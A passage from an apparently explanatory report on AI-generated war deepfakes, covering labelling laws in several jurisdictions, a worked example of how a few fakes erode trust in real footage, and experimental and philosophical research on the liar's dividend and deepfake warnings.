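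The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney were not on the list. They must still obey the law and show by other means that they do. Google signed despite reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) warned that too many overlapping labels could make it harder for people to find the context they need.

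### The anonymous poster

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty under EU law to add a visible label applies to "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use AI for more than purely personal, non-professional purposes. The EBU's statement that EU law has required labels on all AI-generated or modified content since 2 August is therefore much too broad. The guidelines, which are not binding on courts, list individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media as an example of people outside the rule. A spring draft was stricter and would have covered someone who made a deepfake of a mayor and posted it publicly.

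The Commission counts an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, so a creator who makes fake missile strikes and regularly earns a share of X's revenue from them would probably have to label them. An unpaid propagandist who makes the same videos would have no such duty. The rule also applies to creators outside Europe if they expect people in the EU to see the fakes. The guidelines give posting on the globally accessible internet as an example.

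Even among fakes made for money or by governments, several of the cases from this war would escape the labelling duty:

- Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 do not need a label, which excludes everything from the war's first months.
- An account that only reposts somebody else's fake is not a deployer. When @EyeOfGermany reposted the crying soldier in late August, the duty would not have applied unless the account had made the video itself.
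- Photo agencies and newspapers that pass on an AI picture without having made it are not deployers either, although other laws and professional rules may apply to them.
- The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's propaganda unit could claim an exemption.

The Commission defines deepfakes broadly, however, to include people and events that could plausibly exist, so an invented conscript counts as well as an imitation of a real president. The altered satellite image that the Tehran Times posted would also count if somebody had made it with AI after 2 August. To enforce the rule, a European regulator would have to identify the person responsible and collect a fine from them in Tehran.

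Under China's rules, ordinary users must declare AI content they post, and platforms must check posts for hidden metadata. If a platform finds none but detects other signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. Because Weibo requires real-name registration, the authorities can usually identify people who are anonymous to other users. This makes the rules easier to enforce against a forger, but also exposes a witness whose real footage embarrasses the government. If the platform's detector is unreliable, that footage could also be given an official-looking "suspected" label. The rules have little effect on X, which China blocks.

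India's rules would apply to the kind of fake that spread during its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. Large platforms must now ask uploaders whether a clip is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. A forger can lie, and detectors often miss fakes in compressed video. The same amendment gives platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. By the estimate used earlier, fully checking a moderately difficult strike video takes at least three hours and 20 minutes, so a platform might have to remove authentic footage before an analyst could confirm it.

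California's law may do more for real photographs than the other three, though it places no duty on the person who posts them. From January 2027, large platforms must give users a way to see provenance data that meets recognised standards, and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must offer buyers the option of recording such data. Most of the platforms used to spread war footage are American or do business in California, so a witness in Tehran could benefit from a rule that has no equivalent in Iranian or European law.

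When a poster is anonymous and abroad, the duties on AI companies and platforms matter most, because regulators can find and fine those companies. A careless forger may leave a watermark in place, as the maker of the Kerch bridge video did, but others can damage it or use an open model that doesn't add one. None of the four laws would require a label on real video of the 2015 Tianjin explosion passed off as an attack on Iran, because no AI is involved.

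## What fakes and checking costs do to public trust

Most people see a war clip before anyone has checked it, and few will ever look for its signature or watermark. They have to judge it by their rough sense of how much of their feed is fake. As a result, a few extra fakes can lead even a careful person to reject much real footage.

### The eighth fake

Suppose that 80 real clips of a war are in circulation. A viewer acts on a clip, perhaps by sharing it or giving money, only if it is at least 90% likely to be real. Fact-checkers have time to confirm ten of the real clips, and the viewer can't tell the other 70 from fakes. If there are also five fakes, the chance that an unchecked clip is real is:

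70 ÷ (70 + 5) ≈ 93%.

The viewer believes all 75 unchecked clips, including the fakes. With 20 fakes, the chance is:

70 ÷ (70 + 20) ≈ 78%.

Now the viewer rejects all 90 unchecked clips, although 70 of them are real.

The eighth fake discredits all 70 real clips, because it lowers the chance that an unchecked clip is real from 91% to just under 90%. Eight fakes cost $5.60 at Google's price of about 70 cents for a ten-second clip. Confirming the 70 real clips would cost about $9,300 to $31,000, using the earlier estimate of $133 to $440 for a full check. Someone who wants to discredit evidence of a massacre therefore doesn't need anyone to believe the fakes, as long as people know that fakes are around.

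Cheaper checking helps, but how much it helps depends on what the checkers find:

| Fakes in circulation | What checkers do | Chance that an unchecked clip is real | Real clips believed | Fakes believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Confirm 10 real clips | 93% | 80 | 5 |
| 20 | Confirm 10 real clips | 78% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | Confirm 40 real clips | 67% | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | Confirm 10 real clips and expose 13 fakes | 91% | 80 | 7 |

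Confirming 30 more real clips restores trust in those 30 but makes the remaining unchecked clips less credible, because all the fakes are still among them. Exposing 13 fakes restores trust in 70 real clips. It also takes less work per clip than confirming real ones, since an analyst can stop at the first solid contradiction. But checkers don't know in advance which clips are fake. If they chose at random, they would find about four real clips for every fake, and an unchecked clip would stay about 80% likely to be real.

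### What the example leaves out

Viewers don't know how many fakes are in circulation, and those who judge by the famous fakes in the news could easily guess much too high. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, estimated the share for one peacetime event. They ran a detector on material from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and it flagged 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, or about five in every 85. Most of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X. The detector flagged 3.9% of images posted by left-leaning accounts and 9.2% of those posted by right-leaning ones.

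The example also treats all unchecked clips alike, although people rely heavily on who published them. Suppose that 30 of the 70 unchecked real clips come from a news outlet that let through only one of the 20 fakes. A clip from that outlet is 97% likely to be real (30 ÷ 31), so the viewer can believe it without a separate check. If the outlet had let through four fakes, the figure would be 88%, and the viewer would reject its 30 real clips too. This is why mistakes such as the SalamPix affair can do damage out of proportion to the number of fake pictures.

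Allegiance can make the number of fakes irrelevant to what people believe. A committed supporter of one side might accept a flattering clip if it is 50% likely to be real but demand 99% for an embarrassing one. In every row of the table, that person believes the flattering unchecked clips and rejects the embarrassing ones. Commenters in Sudan behaved somewhat like this. Mohamed found that they judged recordings more by source and loyalty than by technical signs. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, similarly argues that whether people believe a fake does not necessarily depend on its technical quality.

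The two explanations can also work together. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* notes that uncertainty can strengthen motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they prefer. When there are too many fakes, a viewer who used to weigh the evidence may give up and go along with their own side.

### Is a video evidence or somebody's word?

*Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (Axios, 2019) explains that people trust video partly because it used to be expensive and slow to fake. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, gives a general account of why fakes weaken real videos as evidence. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of information, in which a signal carries information about an event if it changes the event's probability.

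When fakes become more common, the same video becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a video of a collapsed hospital would appear 60% of the time if the hospital had collapsed and 1% of the time if it had not. Seeing the video multiplies the odds of a collapse by 60. If cheap fakes raise the 1% to 20%, the video multiplies the odds by only three. Someone who had thought a collapse as likely as not would be 98% sure of it in the first case and 75% sure in the second.

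Fakes can also undermine knowledge without changing anyone's beliefs, according to *Real Fakes*. In the first row of the table, the viewer correctly believes 70 unchecked real clips but has the same grounds for believing the five fakes, so it is doubtful whether the viewer knows that any one of those 70 events happened.

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, fears a deeper change. People learn most of what they know about public events from others, and she argues that recordings keep those others honest. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office proved otherwise. Less visibly, but more importantly in Rini's view, people speak more carefully about public events that they know somebody may have recorded. A military spokesman who knows that dozens of people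 were filming a street has a good reason not to deny that a missile hit it.

Rini expects this restraint to weaken through a series of "backstop crises", in which an important recording appears and the person it incriminates calls it a deepfake. Experts argue for weeks and the public splits along party lines. The argument does harm whoever wins it, because everyone learns that people can plausibly dispute even a recording, and officials eventually worry less about being caught on tape.

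Rini argues that losing confidence in video will be more disturbing than knowing that photographs can be altered, which society has coped with for decades, because video grips people more than still pictures do. She also points out that a forger with AI can respond quickly to doubts. If someone questions a recording today, a second one from another angle is strong evidence, as Hamid Vakili's pictures of Niloofar Square were. That evidence will become weaker if generators can produce the second angle too.

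In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) thinks Rini misunderstands why people were entitled to trust recordings. On Rini's view, watching a video is much like seeing the event, and deepfakes reduce it to something like hearing about the event from a stranger. Habgood-Coote compares a recording to a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, without trusting any particular person. Recordings likewise depend on photographers, editors and publishers who follow rules against faking and punish those who break them. Deepfakes make videos less reliable by adding to the rule-breaking, but viewers have always depended on other people.

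He supports this with the history of faked war pictures. After the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government, fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold prints of the Commune's supposed atrocities. He photographed the streets afterwards, posed actors separately and replaced their heads with those of real revolutionaries. Film-makers faked naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898 with toy boats. In 1869 a New York newspaper was already asking, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?"

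Trust in photography recovered, although retouching never stopped. By the late 1890s, American journalists had come to use "fake" as an insult rather than a neutral name for a technique, and news photographers later built a professional identity around not faking. Habgood-Coote concludes that social changes like these, including media reform, deserve more attention than detection software.

The history is a good answer to anyone who calls deepfakes unprecedented, but it is less reassuring about war footage. Rules work when someone can enforce them, as the Los Angeles Times did when it dismissed Brian Walski within a day, but the person behind an anonymous X account has no employer to do that. If trust depends on a well-policed profession, people will have less reason to believe a witness with a phone, who may have the only pictures from places such as Tehran or El Fasher.

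Part of Habgood-Coote's argument is also out of date. He wrote that convincing deepfakes were hard to make because they needed large sets of images, powerful computers and often a skilled impersonator. As of 2026, lower prices and better tools have removed most of those obstacles. His main argument does not depend on deepfakes being hard to make, but the rules it relies on must now restrain far more people.

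Fallis's claim is easier to test than Rini's. If he is right, people who think fakes are common should give less weight to a real video, and an experiment can measure that in minutes. Rini predicts that officials will gradually lie more, which would take years to observe. She calls her claims about the consequences "speculative and somewhat vague".

### Uncertain more often than fooled

Some early experiments suggested that deepfakes confuse more people than they fool. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) cite a British experiment, published in 2020, in which Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people one of three cuts of a well-known deepfake. In it, Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, calls Donald Trump an insulting name. Two cuts ended with the insult, and the third continued until Peele appeared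 and revealed the trick. Participants then answered whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

| Version | Said yes | Said they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| 70 seconds, with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The share who said yes hardly differed, but the versions without the reveal left more people unsure. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after the researchers allowed for how much trust they had started with. The deceptive versions made uncertainty 8.5 percentage points more common, so the estimated effect on average trust through uncertainty was:

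0.085 × 0.175 ≈ 0.015 points.

That is a very small loss of trust from one video. Many such videos might have a larger effect, or people might get used to them. The evidence for the second step, from uncertainty to lower trust, is weaker because the researchers could randomly assign only the videos. Something else about the people who were unsure may explain their lower trust.

The insult was also a poor test of how easily deepfakes fool people, because Obama is known for his composure. A fabricated statement that fits what viewers expect, such as a general's regret over the loss of two jets, would probably convince more of them.

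### Warnings that lower belief in real videos

Warnings about deepfakes can make people suspicious of real videos without helping them recognise fakes. There are signs of this in tweets about the Zelensky deepfake, and stronger evidence in two online experiments that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow ran with American adults in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

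Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73, whereas a useful warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake more. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that warnings raise suspicion of real videos more than of fake ones. But it also gives no sign that this warning helped people tell them apart.

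The second experiment used a real video from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew his party and so might find the promise surprising. The same warning raised the share who thought the video was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share of viewers who correctly agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

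In the invented example, such a warning would raise the viewer's guess at the number of fakes. Someone who had assumed there were five might start to act as if there were 20, and reject 70 real clips even though nobody had made another fake.

Ternovski and colleagues caution that their results apply to one kind of alarming message, which appeared directly above the video. In everyday life, days or weeks may pass between reading a news story about deepfakes and seeing a real clip, and the effect might fade in that time. But people who follow a war closely may see such warnings every day.

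### When politicians call real evidence fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) is the most direct test of the liar's dividend. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, the researchers showed more than 15,000 American adults real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, were no longer in office. Participants read about the remarks, though in two of the experiments some watched the video instead. Some participants then read a made-up reply in which the politician falsely called the story fake.

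The researchers wrote two versions of the reply, one with the message, in effect, that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blaming political opponents and appealing to supporters. The table compares support for the politician after each version with support when there was no reply. The figures are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers typically vary. Researchers in this field often call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

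| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

Falsely claiming that a story was fake worked well against text reports. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read the story without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read it with either reply. The replies gained some support even from voters of the opposing party. In a later experiment with a clearer question, 44% of people who saw no reply believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a false claim that the story was fake.

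Three of the four tests against video showed no clear gain. People may find it harder to believe that a video is fake. But the wording of the replies also differed. A politician answering a written story only had to deny it, while one answering a video had to say that somebody had made a deepfake, a more specific and perhaps less plausible claim.

Falsely calling real evidence fake may not work much better than a simple denial. In one experiment, it won 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but only 0.06 more than a simple denial, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers note that simple denials may have become more effective too, now that people distrust so much of what they see, but they could not test this in the experiment. In other work, they found that fact-checking can eliminate the support a liar gains by calling evidence fake.

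### Have better generators changed the result for video?

The one gain against video came in the later experiment, so video may be losing its advantage. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the later experiment also drew on a different pool of volunteers and ran just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalties were strong.

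The details favour party loyalty as the explanation. If people had come to doubt video in general, the reply that nobody can tell what is true should have gained as well, but only the reply that attacked opponents did. One result out of four is still weak evidence for either explanation.

Both experiments also took place before the video generators behind the Iran war's fakes existed. A person who heard the word "deepfake" in 2022 had probably seen a few celebrity face swaps, but by 2026 the same person may have watched hundreds of AI clips and believed some of them. This makes a politician's denial easier to believe, so video may no longer offer the protection it did in 2021.

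Newer research on political scandals gives mixed results on whether fake video has more effect than fake text. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found, in an experiment with 2,085 people, that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. But WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an American study in which deepfake videos convinced more than 40% of a representative sample that an invented scandal had happened, and text and audio convinced about as many.

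If video still persuades people more than text does, a real video should also be harder to disown. Dan's result therefore suggests that video keeps some of this advantage. The evidence is indirect, because both studies tested fakes rather than asking people to judge a politician's false denial of a real recording. Repeating the 2021 experiment with people who are used to AI video would be a better test.

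Exposing a fake may not undo all its effects. Rini quotes a Reddit user who asked others in January 2018 to make a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya. The user wrote that everyone would know it was fake "but his reputation will be done". A later experiment partly supports this idea. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that deepfakes made people think worse of a politician even when they recognised the video as fake. American participants who watched it twice thought even worse of the politician, but did not find the claims more believable. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the week.

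Lasting dislike could also limit the liar's dividend, because someone who half believes a video is fake may still think less of the person in it. The researchers did not test this with real videos that a politician had falsely called fake.

### What a label does to everything without one

A label on one item can change what people think of the items around it. Ternovski and colleagues cite research on written news by Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and others, who put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People then judged the unmarked headlines to be more accurate, which the researchers called the implied truth effect.

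This reaction can be reasonable. In the last row of the table, fact-checkers expose 13 of the 20 fakes, and the chance that an unlabelled clip is real rises from 78% to 91%. Viewers are right to trust unlabelled clips more, but they will also put more trust in the seven fakes that the checkers missed. A platform that labels only the AI clips it can detect may help forgers who remove the watermark.

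Labels that mark authentic pictures should have the opposite effect. When checkers confirm 40 real clips instead of ten, the chance that an unconfirmed clip is real falls from 78% to 67%. A camera symbol beside photographs with Content Credentials could make viewers doubt those without it.

An experiment on provenance labels therefore has to measure belief in real and fake pictures, each with and without a label. If researchers reported only that people trusted labelled photographs more, they would miss any loss of trust in real photographs taken by people whose phones can't sign them.

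These predictions come from arithmetic and from research on headlines. People may respond differently to war pictures, because a headline takes seconds to read, while a photograph of a dead child can persuade them before they notice a small symbol in the corner.

### Low trust and good judgement

Surveys of trust often treat all distrust as harm, although distrusting a dishonest source is good judgement. A better measure is the gap between how often people believe real items and how often they believe fakes:

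| | Real clips believed | Fakes believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| After a general warning | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| After useful training | 85% | 20% | 65 points |

These figures are invented. The warning made people more suspicious of everything, and they now reject half of the real clips. Someone who looked only at the fakes would miss this and conclude that the warning and the training had worked equally well.

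Researchers have had some success with training. One of them writes in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. This does not contradict the experiments on warnings, because teaching people what to look for is different from telling them to worry. But tests of training should also check that people still believe real videos, since trainees may learn to mistake ordinary flaws, such as a blurred hand, for signs of a fake.

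*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites a study in which people could not tell deepfakes from real videos better than chance but overestimated their ability to do so. Overconfident people are more likely to post that a real photograph is obviously AI instead of waiting for a fact-check.

Trust in the news was low years before the latest AI generators arrived, so AI war fakes can't explain that earlier distrust, though they may have added to it. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, only 23% to 33% of participants who heard no claim of fakery said they trusted the media. In a 2019 survey that the researchers cite, 90% of Americans thought altered images and videos caused confusion.

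The false claims in the experiments did not lower trust in the media any further, except when compared with an apology. Perhaps people who already distrust the media have little trust left to lose, or one politician's denial is too minor to change a general attitude. General trust is also a crude measure of what matters in a war. Someone can distrust "the media" and still believe a reporter in Gaza whose work they have followed for years.

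### From American politicians to bombed streets

All the experiments described here used statements or scandals involving politicians, mostly with American participants in peacetime. They are good evidence that doubt can spread from fakes to real recordings, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is when people judge war footage.

In the experiments on false claims of fakery, participants could see and hear a politician making the remark. The photograph of the Minab cemetery, by contrast, showed neither anyone speaking nor the people responsible for the strike, so someone who wanted to dismiss it didn't have to explain away a familiar face and voice. The protection that video gave in 2021 may therefore never have extended to pictures of graves, craters or missile fragments.

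Loyalties are also stronger in a war than in a disagreement about an offensive remark. This could make people quicker to believe claims that the enemy faked a picture. It could also make experiments less relevant, because people who have already chosen a side may ignore both the picture and the denial. Residents can check some claims themselves. Someone in Tehran who heard the explosion on Borhan Street needed much less help from a fact-checker than someone watching from Berlin.

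The cost of being wrong differs as well, and with it the level of certainty a person should demand. Suppose that staying at home when a warning is real would be 100 times as bad as leaving because of a false one. If *p* is the chance that the warning is real, leaving is the better choice when:

*p* × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 1, or *p* above about 1%.

The viewer in the first example demanded 90%, a sensible threshold for accusing an army of a war crime but a reckless one for deciding whether to leave a building. People in danger have to act on reports they mostly disbelieve, so forgers can still frighten them even when they doubt everything. Fake screams and rumours of approaching convoys may have driven some Sudanese families from their homes in this way. Experiments that measure only whether participants believe a video would miss that harm, because a family can think a warning is probably fake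 and still leave.
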